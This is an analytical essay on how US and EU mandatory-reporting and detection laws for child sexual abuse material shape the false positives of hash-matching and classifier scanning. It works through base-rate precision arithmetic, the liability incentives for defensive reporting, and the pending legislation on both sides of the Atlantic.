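# How mandatory reporting laws shape false positives in automated detection

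## Reporting duties and the errors of automated detection

Online services store and carry billions of photos, videos and messages, a small fraction of which are illegal. Laws in the United States and the European Union govern what a service must or may do about the illegal material. The most developed of these laws concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of child sexual abuse or exploitation. American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit organization, through its CyberTipline, which opened in 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, about 170,000 from members of the public and the rest from companies.

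According to Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* for 2025, automated tools detected 99.73% of the child-abuse content on which the company acted in services such as Outlook, OneDrive and Xbox.

Such software can flag lawful content or an innocent person as a violation (a false positive) or miss a real violation (a false negative). When it misses a real case, the abuse may continue. When it flags a lawful photo, a stranger may look at a family's private pictures, the owner may lose an email account, and a police officer may open a file on someone who did nothing wrong. False positives also burden the police. The Washington Times (2026) reported that poor-quality reports "overwhelm investigators", who then chase bogus leads.

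### Four duties

"Mandatory reporting" can refer to any of four duties, and a law can impose any one of them without the others. A duty to search requires a service to examine its users' content for violations. A duty to report requires it to tell an authority about a violation it knows of. A duty to preserve requires it to keep the evidence, and a duty to remove or block requires it to take the content down or cut off access.

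Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a service with actual knowledge of apparent CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline, but does not require the service to search for it. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended how long a service must keep the contents of a report from 90 days to one year. The reporting statute does not require a service to remove the material. When NCMEC notifies a company that it is hosting such an image, removal depends on the company's own terms of service.

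European Union law permits services to search private messages for CSAM but does not require it. The permission comes from a temporary exemption from the rules on confidential communications, which runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*. EU law does require hosting services to tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, and to remove terrorist content when an authority orders it. A 2022 proposal included binding orders that would make a service search. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave up these orders in autumn 2025 in favor of voluntary detection, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

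Most searching for CSAM is voluntary in both the United States and Europe, but US companies must report the CSAM they learn of. A company that never searches therefore has much less to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the total.

### The path of one flagged photo

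Microsoft's published procedures give a fair picture of what happens when someone attaches a photo to an email on a service that scans attachments.

1. Scan. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the photo and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. Flag. If the fingerprint matches an entry on the list, the system marks the photo as a probable violation.
3. Human review. A trained employee may look at the photo. Companies differ on whether this happens every time, and on whether it happens before the report goes out.
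4. Report. The company files a report with NCMEC. Microsoft's reports include the account's ID and username, the time of the event and the internet address.
5. Account action. The company suspends the account, blocks access to it or restricts the content inside it.
6. Appeal. The user fills in a web form and asks for the account back.
7. Police. NCMEC's staff try to work out where the incident took place and make the report available to a police force there.

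Microsoft acts on accounts whose content it has already reported, so the report has been sent by the time a user learns that anything is wrong. The user's appeal concerns the account. Of the 22,651 consumer accounts it acted on for child-abuse content in 2025, Microsoft reinstated 15.08%, or about 3,400, after an appeal and further review of the content. The company does not say why it reversed these decisions, so they cannot all be counted as scanner errors.

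NCMEC classifies a report as a "referral" if it has enough detail for the police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It labels reports with less detail, or about an image that has gone viral, "informational". More than one in ten industry reports in 2025 did not include enough information to determine where the offense took place.

NCMEC traced 77% of the year's reports to users outside the United States. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews voluntary scanning in the EU by five companies (Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people), all of which send their findings to NCMEC. Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. A photo that one German emails to another can reach the German police through an American nonprofit, under an American reporting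 duty, even if the photo was flagged by mistake.

### Hash matching and classifiers

Two kinds of software do the flagging, and they go wrong for different reasons.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of material already identified as illegal. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash. A perceptual hash also finds near copies, such as cropped, resized or filtered images. The best known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. Hash matching cannot detect material that has not already been identified, such as a newly made abuse image.

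A hash match can be wrong because two unrelated pictures have nearly the same hash, or because a lawful picture is on the list. In the second case, every service that uses the list will flag every copy of that picture. NCMEC guards against this by having analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. Microsoft's analysts recheck hashes from outside sources before relying on them.

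A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to score how likely new content is to be a violation. It learns patterns that tend to separate violations from other content, so it can catch abuse images that nobody has seen before. A similar model can score text conversations for grooming, meaning an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes. Classifiers also make a different kind of mistake, because they score content by its resemblance to past examples rather than checking it against a list of confirmed cases. A classifier may, for example, flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath.

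A classifier gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags it. A higher threshold flags less lawful content but misses more real cases. Perceptual hashing requires a similar choice about how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A better model can reduce both errors, but for any given model, reducing one generally increases the other. The European Commission also describes this trade-off and adds that the service can choose the balance that suits it.

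### Why rare violations produce many false flags

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. It is the number that matters to whoever receives the flags, since it tells a reviewer or a police officer how far to trust one. Precision depends on the quality of the detector, but also on the base rate, which is the share of all scanned items that are real violations. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of real violations that the system catches, and *f* for the share of lawful items that it wrongly flags. Then:

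precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term at the bottom can swamp the first even if *f* is very small.

The value of *b* can be tiny. In its 2024 filing under the EU exemption, Microsoft reported that it had scanned over 9.6 billion images and videos worldwide in its messaging and email services and had identified over 26,000 as child-abuse imagery, which is 0.00027%, or about one item in 370,000. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft used hash matching here, which finds only known material. The table shows what would follow at four different error rates, assuming that all 26,000 are real and that the system missed nothing. The error rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of Microsoft's system.

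| Assumed rate of false flags | False flags among 9.6 billion items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 960 | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | under 3% |

Even a detector that wrongly flags only one lawful item in 10,000 would flag about 37 lawful pictures for every illegal one on this traffic. If employees review every flag, they look at close to a million private images that they had no reason to see. If nobody reviews the flags, those images go to NCMEC, and some of them to the police.

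The same detector, with its software unchanged, would be more precise on a hard drive seized by police than in the mail system. If one in ten pictures on the drive were CSAM, it would find 100,000 real ones among a million pictures and wrongly flag 90, a precision of 99.9%.

A precision figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the scanned material is CSAM. The European Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate when it notes that Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, says its classifier can be set to 99% precision, and glosses this as "a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if at least about 9% of the scanned material is CSAM, which is more than 30,000 times the share that Microsoft found in its traffic. In Microsoft's traffic, a 0.1% false positive rate would mean 9.6 million false flags and a precision of about 0.25%.

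In practice, hash matching appears to be much more accurate than the table's more pessimistic rows. The Commission repeats an estimate, from the computer scientist Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to Congress, that PhotoDNA falsely matches no more than one image in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft should have expected an average of 0.2 false matches in 2024. It recorded reversals of its own decisions on 22 items out of 26,000, which is a good record, though it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed. It is also about a hundred times the number that the estimate implies, which suggests that chance resemblance between fingerprints doesn't cause most of the errors. The list and the people applying the rules are more likely sources.

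Yubo told the Commission that human moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 conversations its classifier flagged as grooming. That figure comes from a service for young people, where grooming is presumably far more common than CSAM is in ordinary email.

Much of the public dispute over scanning comes from confusing the matching of known images with the detection of new ones. In 2023 a group of scientists warned in an open letter that scanning the messages of a single app in the EU would generate "millions of errors every day". In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what the number was based on, and pointed out that critics had said the same about PhotoDNA and that the "false positive apocalypse" never arrived. Microsoft's 22 reversals indicate that the Centre is right about PhotoDNA, but a good record in matching known images is poor evidence about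 software that has to judge new ones. The arithmetic behind the scientists' warning is simple, since a billion messages a day with one error in a thousand would produce a million errors a day. In a letter of September 2025, quoted by the campaigner Patrick Breyer (2025) in *'Danger to Democracy'*, more than 500 scientists specifically criticised the detection of unknown material, which they said no algorithm can do "without committing a large number of errors". Neither side could supply the number on which the dispute depends, a measured error rate for a classifier running on a large messaging service's real traffic.

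### Who sets the balance

Formally, a service's engineers set the threshold for CSAM detection. No American statute specifies one, and the Commission describes the setting as the provider's choice. But the law still influences that choice. The American reporting statute fines a large service up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one. It has no comparable fine for a mistaken report, and a neighboring section shields services from most lawsuits over their reporting. A company lawyer who reads those provisions together might well advise defensive reporting, which means reporting weak suspicions mainly to avoid a penalty for staying silent.

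The same statute could also lead a cautious company to search less, because the fine applies only to what a service knows about, and a service that does not search knows little. In the EU, by contrast, a service that scans under the exemption must use technology that limits errors as far as possible and must publish its error figures every year.

The question in what follows is therefore whether the balance between false positives and false negatives is set by the engineer who picks the threshold or by the law that determines which error costs the company more.

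## What United States law requires of a service

Section 2258A of title 18 sets out the American duty to report CSAM. Much of its influence on false positives comes from a few phrases that Congress left undefined and from choices it left to companies.

### When the duty begins

The duty applies to a "provider", meaning a company that carries messages or stores files for other people. Under the U.S. Code, a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has actual knowledge of facts or circumstances that show an "apparent violation" of certain federal laws, mainly those against making, sharing and possessing CSAM. The statute sets no deadline in hours or days and does not require anyone to look at the picture before reporting it.

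A company must report once it knows facts that make a crime apparent, even if it has not concluded that its user committed one. An employee who opens a file and sees the abuse of a small child plainly knows enough. It is much less clear whether a company knows enough when its software matches a file to a list, or when a classifier gives a photo a score of 0.6 and nobody has opened it.

Congress did not define "apparent". In February 2025, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida had to interpret the word in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc.* and found two ordinary meanings in the dictionary, "manifest" and "seeming". A service must report a doubtful photo of a young-looking adult if the word means "seeming", but not if it means "manifest".

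In *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) explains that the judge relied on the tags NCMEC attaches to some of the hashes it shares. A match with an image tagged "apparent CSAM" triggered the duty to report, but a match with one tagged "unconfirmed CSAM" did not. By that logic, a classifier score that nobody has checked would seem closer to "unconfirmed". But the parties settled, and in February 2026 the court vacated the order, which erased its legal effect. The judge had found no earlier ruling that defined the phrase except in passing, so companies still have little case law to guide them.

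The duty covers only violations that have apparently happened. If a provider learns of facts indicating that a CSAM offense may be planned or imminent, the statute permits a report but does not require it.

### What the statute leaves to the company

The statute does not require a provider to search, or to monitor its users or their messages. If a company searches on government orders, a court may treat it as an arm of the government and exclude what it finds under the Fourth Amendment. Pfefferkorn made a related argument in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), writing that a settlement between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and a large platform endangered the prosecution of CSAM offenders. The FTC had accused the platform of "doing little to block" CSAM.

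The provider also decides what goes into a report. The statute lists the user's email and internet addresses, the time of the upload, the location, the image itself and the complete message that contained it, but leaves every item to "the sole discretion of the provider". A provider can therefore meet its duty with an almost empty report, though it risks a fine if it knowingly files none. This helps to explain why so many industry reports contain too little information for NCMEC to locate the offense.

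NCMEC has less freedom than the companies. After its review, it must make each report available to at least one law enforcement agency, and a December 2025 amendment extends this requirement to all supplemental data in the report. NCMEC can label a report as informational, but the statute does not authorize it to withhold one that looks like a mistake.

### The changes of 2024

The REPORT Act of 2024 lengthened the preservation period to one year and allows a provider to keep the contents of a report for longer to fight child exploitation. It also raised the maximum fines and tied them to a company's size. The old maximums were $150,000 for a first failure to report and $300,000 for a later one. They are now $850,000 and $1 million for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, and $600,000 and $850,000 for a smaller one. These fines differ far less than the companies' means, so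 a $600,000 fine could close a small photo-sharing site, while an $850,000 fine would be negligible for Google.

The Act added two crimes to the list, sex trafficking of a minor and enticement (persuading a minor into illegal sexual activity). This may be its most important change for false positives, and its least noticed. Before 2024 the duty concerned images and videos. Evidence of enticement or trafficking usually lies in conversations, and no list of hashes can identify a new conversation. To find these crimes, a company needs user complaints, employees who read messages, or a classifier that scores text. Congress did not require anyone to use classifiers, but it extended the duty to an area where hash matching, the more accurate of the two detection methods, does not work. It also invited NCMEC to issue guidelines on the signs of trafficking and enticement.

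### Immunity for mistaken reports

The Stored Communications Act, a privacy law from the 1980s, generally forbids providers to voluntarily disclose the contents of their customers' communications. It makes an exception for reports to NCMEC, and it gives a provider that relied in good faith on a legal permission to disclose a complete defense against lawsuits.

Section 2258B adds a broader shield. Nobody may bring a civil claim or a criminal charge against a provider "arising from the performance of the reporting or preservation responsibilities" that the law gives it. The shield has four exceptions. It does not cover a provider that

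- engaged in intentional misconduct;
- acted with actual malice, which in defamation law means making a statement knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is;
- recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of causing physical injury, without legal justification; or
- acted for a purpose unrelated to its functions under the reporting and disclosure laws.

A service keeps its immunity even if it is negligent, or if it recklessly disregards the risk of harm that is not physical, such as an arrest, the loss of a job or a dispute over the custody of a child. The REPORT Act gave similar but weaker immunity to NCMEC's contractors and to people who report images of their own childhood abuse. Under the statute's text, both groups lose it if they are negligent.

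*Lawshe* was a rare attempt to overcome this shield. William Lawshe stored legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud. According to his complaint, whose allegations the judge had to accept as true at that stage, Verizon's contractor Synchronoss compared customers' files with hash lists and instantly sent every match to NCMEC without human review. Synchronoss reported two of his pictures, one that matched an image tagged "apparent" and one that matched an image tagged "unconfirmed". In its report on the "unconfirmed" match, it stated that it had viewed the whole file and that the file showed a prepubescent minor. Lawshe alleged that both statements were false and that the barest review would have shown that the people in both pictures were adults. The report led to a search of nearly all his digital records and to his arrest, but the authorities later dropped the charges.

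The judge dismissed the claims over the "apparent" match but allowed those over the "unconfirmed" match to proceed, for two reasons. First, the shield covers only reports that the statute requires, and the statute did not require one for a match with an "unconfirmed" image. On that reading, the shield would also not cover a permitted report about a planned crime. Second, a company that falsely claims to have viewed a file may have acted with actual malice.

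Pfefferkorn welcomed the decision to vacate the order, although she had criticized careless reports, writing that false positives "cost the provider nothing but cost the user dearly" and that a "kick the can down the road" approach diverts NCMEC and the police from children in real danger. She objected that courts cannot examine tens of millions of reports one by one, and that a company facing such lawsuits might stop looking, as the law allows. She found only two earlier suits involving section 2258B, against AT&T in 2013 and against Meta and Yahoo in 2020, and both failed.

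The best evidence that companies respond to this arrangement comes from Amazon. In the first half of 2025 it filed hundreds of thousands of reports after scanning data intended for training AI models. In January 2026, as Pfefferkorn recounts, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon believed it had "over-reported these cases to NCMEC to avoid accidentally missing something", and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. This is probably as close as a large company will come to admitting defensive reporting. The case is unusual because the images came from training data and the mistakes had no unwarranted consequences for users. A company might be more careful when a report names one of its customers.

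### Comparing the two risks

A company that fails to report can now face lawsuits from victims as well as fines, which the Attorney General enforces. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), victims whose abuse images had appeared on Twitter sued the company. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the appeals court held that it protected Twitter from the claim that the company had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking. The court did not extend that protection to the claims that Twitter had negligently failed to report the material to NCMEC and had made reporting too difficult for users. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group involved in the case, wrote in *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In* that both claims will go ahead. They have survived a motion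 to dismiss but are still a long way from a verdict.

A little arithmetic shows how lopsided the incentives can become. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged item is real CSAM, *F* the fine, *q* the probability that staying silent about a real item ends in that fine, and *C* the average cost to the company of reporting a lawful item. Silence costs the company *p* × *q* × *F* on average, and reporting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

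*p* > *C* / (*C* + *q* × *F*)

Suppose that *q* is one in a thousand and *F* is $850,000, so that *q* × *F* is $850. If a mistaken automated report costs the company one dollar, it saves money by reporting anything with more than about a 0.12% chance of being real. Among items at that cutoff, roughly 850 lawful ones would go to NCMEC for each illegal one. If one wrongly reported customer in a thousand sued and won $100,000, *C* would rise to about $100 and the cutoff to about 10.5%. These values are invented, and nobody publishes the real ones, but they suggest that even a small chance of liability for mistaken reports could greatly change a company's behavior. That is why *Lawshe* alarmed the industry's lawyers and why some users might have wanted the order to stand.

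A serious objection to this calculation is that the fine applies only to a knowing and willful failure to report. A reviewer who examines a photo and honestly decides that it shows an adult has not willfully failed to report it, so *q* should be close to zero for honest mistakes. If *q* is exactly zero, the cutoff is 100%, and the fine gives the company no reason to report a doubtful photo. How much the statute encourages defensive reporting therefore depends on how far company lawyers trust the words "knowingly and willfully" to protect them while nobody has settled what an "apparent violation" is. Amazon's explanation suggests that it did not want to rely on that protection. But Amazon could have behaved the same way without any fine, for fear of missing a real child or of the headlines that would follow.

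### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress chose a different trigger for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, and its duties for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. The law firm Orrick says in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the Act covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user content. The law firm Wiley notes in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that the Act excludes email services and broadband providers.

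A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid written request from the person in it or someone acting for them. The request must be signed, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Each violation can cost it up to $53,088.

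The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image was lawful. It has no equivalent of copyright law's counter-notice, which lets an uploader contest a complaint and have the material restored unless the complainant sues. An uploader whose lawful image is removed has only whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

| | CSAM reporting | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
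| What triggers the duty | Actual knowledge of an apparent violation | A valid request |
| What the service must do | Report to NCMEC and preserve the contents | Remove the image and known identical copies |
| Time allowed | "As soon as reasonably possible" | 48 hours |
| Maximum penalty for inaction | $600,000 to $1 million, for a knowing and willful failure | $53,088 per violation |
| Protection for mistakes | Immunity, unless an exception applies | Immunity for good-faith removal |

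Wrongly removing a picture under the TAKE IT DOWN Act usually harms the user much less than a police investigation would, but the platform also has less reason to avoid the mistake. It has two days to decide whether a stranger's picture was shared with consent, often with little evidence beyond the requester's word, and the Act penalizes it only for leaving up a picture it should have removed. The easiest policy is therefore to remove whatever people ask it to remove.

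The National Law Review reports that the FTC has advised businesses to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing. If a platform adds the hash of a lawful picture to its blocklist after a false request, it will block every later upload of the same picture without a new request or decision.

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform duties on the day they took effect. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026), it sent warning letters to twelve "nudify" sites, which generate fake nude pictures of real people. The agency told each site to comply immediately but did not formally find that it had broken the law. In September the agency was still explaining how to report a platform that had ignored a request, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). It does not appear to have sued any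 platform under the Act by early December 2026. Early enforcement has concerned sites that failed to act, and people whose lawful pictures are removed have no comparable way to report that to the agency.

### The STOP CSAM Act and other pending bills

The STOP CSAM Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Dick Durbin (Democrat), would change a service's liability more than any other bill. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services and app stores in federal court. A victim could sue a company that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or aided the exploitation or hosted CSAM, according to anoni.net's *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Legisletter's summary, *S. 1829*, adds that survivors could claim $300,000 in damages with no filing deadline, that Section 230 would not block their claims,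 and that platforms that intentionally host the material could face fines of up to $5 million.

The word "recklessly" matters most for automated detection. Recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and disregarding it, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. Under current law, a company can argue that an unreviewed classifier score of 0.6 gives it no knowledge of an apparent violation. Under the bill, a victim's lawyer could show a jury the same score as evidence that the company knew of a risk and did nothing. A cautious company would respond by lowering its threshold or deleting borderline images without waiting for a reviewer. The bill could also weaken the advantage a company now gains by not searching, because a plaintiff might call that choice reckless. More searching would reduce false negatives, which victims have good reason to want, but it would also produce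 more false positives.

Encrypted services are the hardest case because a company cannot check messages it cannot read. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026) describes the compromise in the STOP CSAM Act. A court could not hold a company liable solely because it uses end-to-end encryption, but it could admit the encryption as evidence of motive or intent. A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting CSAM would have a defense if it proved at trial that it removed the material in time after learning of it, that it tried in good faith and could not remove it, or that removal was impossible without compromising encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that this defense comes too late for a small service, which may weaken its encryption to avoid a lawsuit. More than 100 organizations that fight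 child exploitation and trafficking support the bill and argue that access to the courts would finally make complicit companies change.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act in June 2025. In December 2025, Senator Dick Durbin asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ron Wyden objected, according to *Durbin Calls On Congress To Pass His Bill* (2025), from Durbin's office. In July 2026, Senator Hawley announced that he had negotiated to include the bill in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the STOP CSAM Act would also add penalties for certain platforms that fail to report.

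Two other bills would affect lawsuits but not what triggers the duty to report. In November 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration, which would make the right to sue more useful. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and the House has not taken up, would let people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves.

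The House's version of the defense bill does not contain the STOP CSAM Act's right to sue. Negotiators from the House and Senate had not published their final text by 5 December 2026. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, written for the EFF, Mullin (2026) expected Congress to vote the following week.

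## What European Union law permits and may soon require

American law mainly regulates what a company does after it finds abuse material, while European law also regulates the search itself. A company that scans private messages in the EU needs an exception from the rules on confidential communications. The EU's institutions have argued for more than four years over a permanent law to replace the temporary exception.

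### Why scanning a message needs an exception

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. Article 5(1) covers their content, and Article 6(1) covers traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. Software that compares every attachment with a list of hashes processes the private correspondence of millions of people whom nobody suspects. In European law the scan itself is therefore an intrusion, even if the software flags nothing. American disputes tend to focus on the lawful pictures that a system flags, while European disputes also concern the far larger number that it scans without flagging.

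The directive covers only communications services. It does not cover photos in cloud accounts, and existing rules do not stop companies from searching public posts, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working paper on the permanent law. A company therefore needs the exception to scan a family photo that someone emails, but not one that a phone backs up to the cloud. General data protection law applies in both cases.

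### How the exception lapsed and came back

Regulation 2021/1232 created the exception in July 2021. It suspended the two articles for webmail, messaging apps and similar services that do not rely on phone numbers, so that companies could search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. The EU intended it as a stopgap and extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it for two more years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission extends current exemptions for detection of child sexual abuse material* (2025).

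On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an amended version of the extension, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The Council backed the Commission's text without changes, and talks between Parliament and the Council failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail with legal vacuum expected* (2026). On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228.

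The exception expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning. Manaud, in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*, reports that the Commission refused to comment on whether this was legal. The Commission called proactive scanning "the only way to find out about the abuse" but added that child protection should not depend on companies' business decisions.

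Four companies planned to keep scanning without an exception that EU institutions had treated as necessary. They evidently feared the consequences of stopping more than a privacy case. The duty to limit errors was a condition of the exception and presumably lapsed with it, leaving general data protection law as the main check on careless scanning.

One large platform, by contrast, stopped searching in 2020. Reports of abuse from EU services fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to *The petition no one would sign*, a campaign page of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets abuse images taken down and wants the EU to pass the permanent law. The figure includes both correct and mistaken reports, so it doesn't show how many children went undiscovered because of the pause. But given the record of hash matching, most of the missing reports would probably have concerned real material.

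In July, Parliament passed the *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) at second reading. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) attributes this to a political maneuver by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The Council adopted the renewed law later that month. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1881 and gives its last day as 3 April 2028, five days earlier than Telecompaper's date. The renewed exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, so apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain outside it.

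### Three versions of a permanent law

The proposed permanent law, which opponents call "Chat Control", is officially meant to prevent and combat child sexual abuse. It would create an EU Centre to keep lists of abuse material and receive companies' reports. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the dispute is over whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan suspicious ones.

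The Commission's proposal of May 2022 went further than either. National authorities could have obtained detection orders requiring a service to search all its users' content for known images, new images and grooming. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device examines a message before it is encrypted.

Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It accepted compulsory orders for known and new images, but only if a judicial authority issued them against individual users or a specific group. The authority would need reasonable grounds to suspect a link with abuse material, "even an indirect one". Parliament's version did not cover grooming, and it protected encryption.

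The Council took longest to reach a position. Denmark, which chaired its meetings in late 2025, first tried to revive compulsory orders. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against the proposal, objected in *Denmark wants to break the Council deadlock on the CSA Regulation* that the orders amounted to unlawful mass scanning. Denmark then gave them up, and its chair told the other governments that the Danes "had hoped for more", according to the German government's leaked memo *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025). The Council's position would make the exception permanent for known images, new images and grooming, and would require services to assess and reduce the risk of abuse.

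| Version | Whose private messages | Who sets the threshold | Which mistake costs the service more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exception, 2021 and 2026 | Any user's, if the service chooses to search | The service | Flagging too much |
| Commission, 2022 | Every user's, under an order | The service, under an authority's supervision | Missing real cases |
| Parliament, 2023 | Those of users whom a judicial authority has reason to suspect | The service, under an order | Missing real cases among those users |
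| Council, 2025 | Any user's, if the service chooses to search | The service | Flagging too much |

The last column is an inference from the incentives, since none of the versions sets a penalty for either mistake. A service under an order has to show the authority that it is searching effectively, and finding little looks like disobedience. A service that searches by choice breaks no duty by missing something, but it may lose its legal cover if it scans carelessly and a regulator checks. Four of the five companies that the Commission reviewed are American, so the fine for failing to report to NCMEC applies to them whatever the EU decides.

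Parliament's version would raise precision more than any likely improvement in software. If a classifier caught 90% of real violations and wrongly flagged one lawful item in a thousand, only about one flag in 400 would be right in Microsoft's traffic. If the same classifier scanned only suspected users' files, and one in a hundred of those were illegal, nine flags in ten would be right. But scanning only suspected users cannot find abusers whom nobody suspects, and child-protection groups see finding them as the main reason to scan.

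### The compromise text of May 2026

Cyprus chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026. On 26 May it circulated a text that combined the targeted orders Parliament wanted with the voluntary scanning the governments wanted. Cyprus described the parts as modular, meaning negotiators could drop some of them.

Article Z would permit own-initiative searches, the new name for voluntary detection. A service could search private content only as far as strictly necessary. It would have to use the EU Centre's indicators (the hashes and other data that identify abuse material) and tell the Centre its plans beforehand, with a suggested notice period of five days. A national authority could suspend a search if it concluded that the service was not meeting these conditions. The same rules would apply to private files in cloud storage, which services can search today without an exception.

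Any mistake in the Centre's list would spread to every service that uses it, as with NCMEC's list. Parliament and the Council disagreed on when the rules should start. According to a Council of the EU paper of 29 May, the governments wanted own-initiative searches to begin immediately, but companies' reporting duties and much of the Centre's work to wait four years. Parliament wanted most of the law to apply at once and the Centre to start after nine months. On the Council's timetable, companies would scan for years without the Centre's list.

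Article Y would allow compulsory orders, but only against specific users, and only with "clear indications" that they have used the service for abuse in the past 12 months. They need not be suspects in the criminal sense. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A national authority sends the service a draft request that names the users, the indicators and the duration.
2. The service answers with a plan that describes the technology and safeguards it would use. The EU Centre may comment too.
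3. If the authority still wants the order, it forwards the plan, with any amendments, to a court or an independent administrative body.
4. That body decides. An order can last up to 24 months for images and, if the law covers grooming at all, 12 months for that.

Because the authority can amend the plan, it could in effect change the threshold that the service proposed. No earlier version gave a public body such direct influence over the settings.

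The Presidency lists reports from voluntary searches among the possible grounds for a "clear indication". A false positive from a company's own scan could help to justify an order to search the same person for two years. That search would use the Centre's indicators, so if a bad entry among them caused the first flag, the second search would probably repeat the error.

An innocent person can also come under suspicion when the software correctly identifies abuse material. Vera K. Wilde's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) describes about 2,300 investigations that specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open in 2024. Somebody had hijacked accounts on several platforms and used them to post abuse material. Automated systems flagged the posts, and one of the thirteen prosecutors who handle this work had to read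 each referral before dropping it. Raising the detection threshold would not have helped, because the material was real and the account holders had not posted it. The requirement of clear indications might not help either, since a hijacked account looks like one whose owner posted the material.

Under the May text, services must report "potential" online child sexual abuse to the EU Centre, a broader duty than in American law, which requires reports of an "apparent violation". An unreviewed classifier score of 0.6 may not make a violation apparent, but it is hard to deny that it indicates a potential one. By 11 May, negotiators had provisionally agreed the reporting articles and a decision to count handbooks on how to groom and abuse children as abuse material. If a service must report nearly everything it flags, its main way to keep lawful pictures out of the reports is the threshold it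 sets for flagging.

### Article 10 and the missing number

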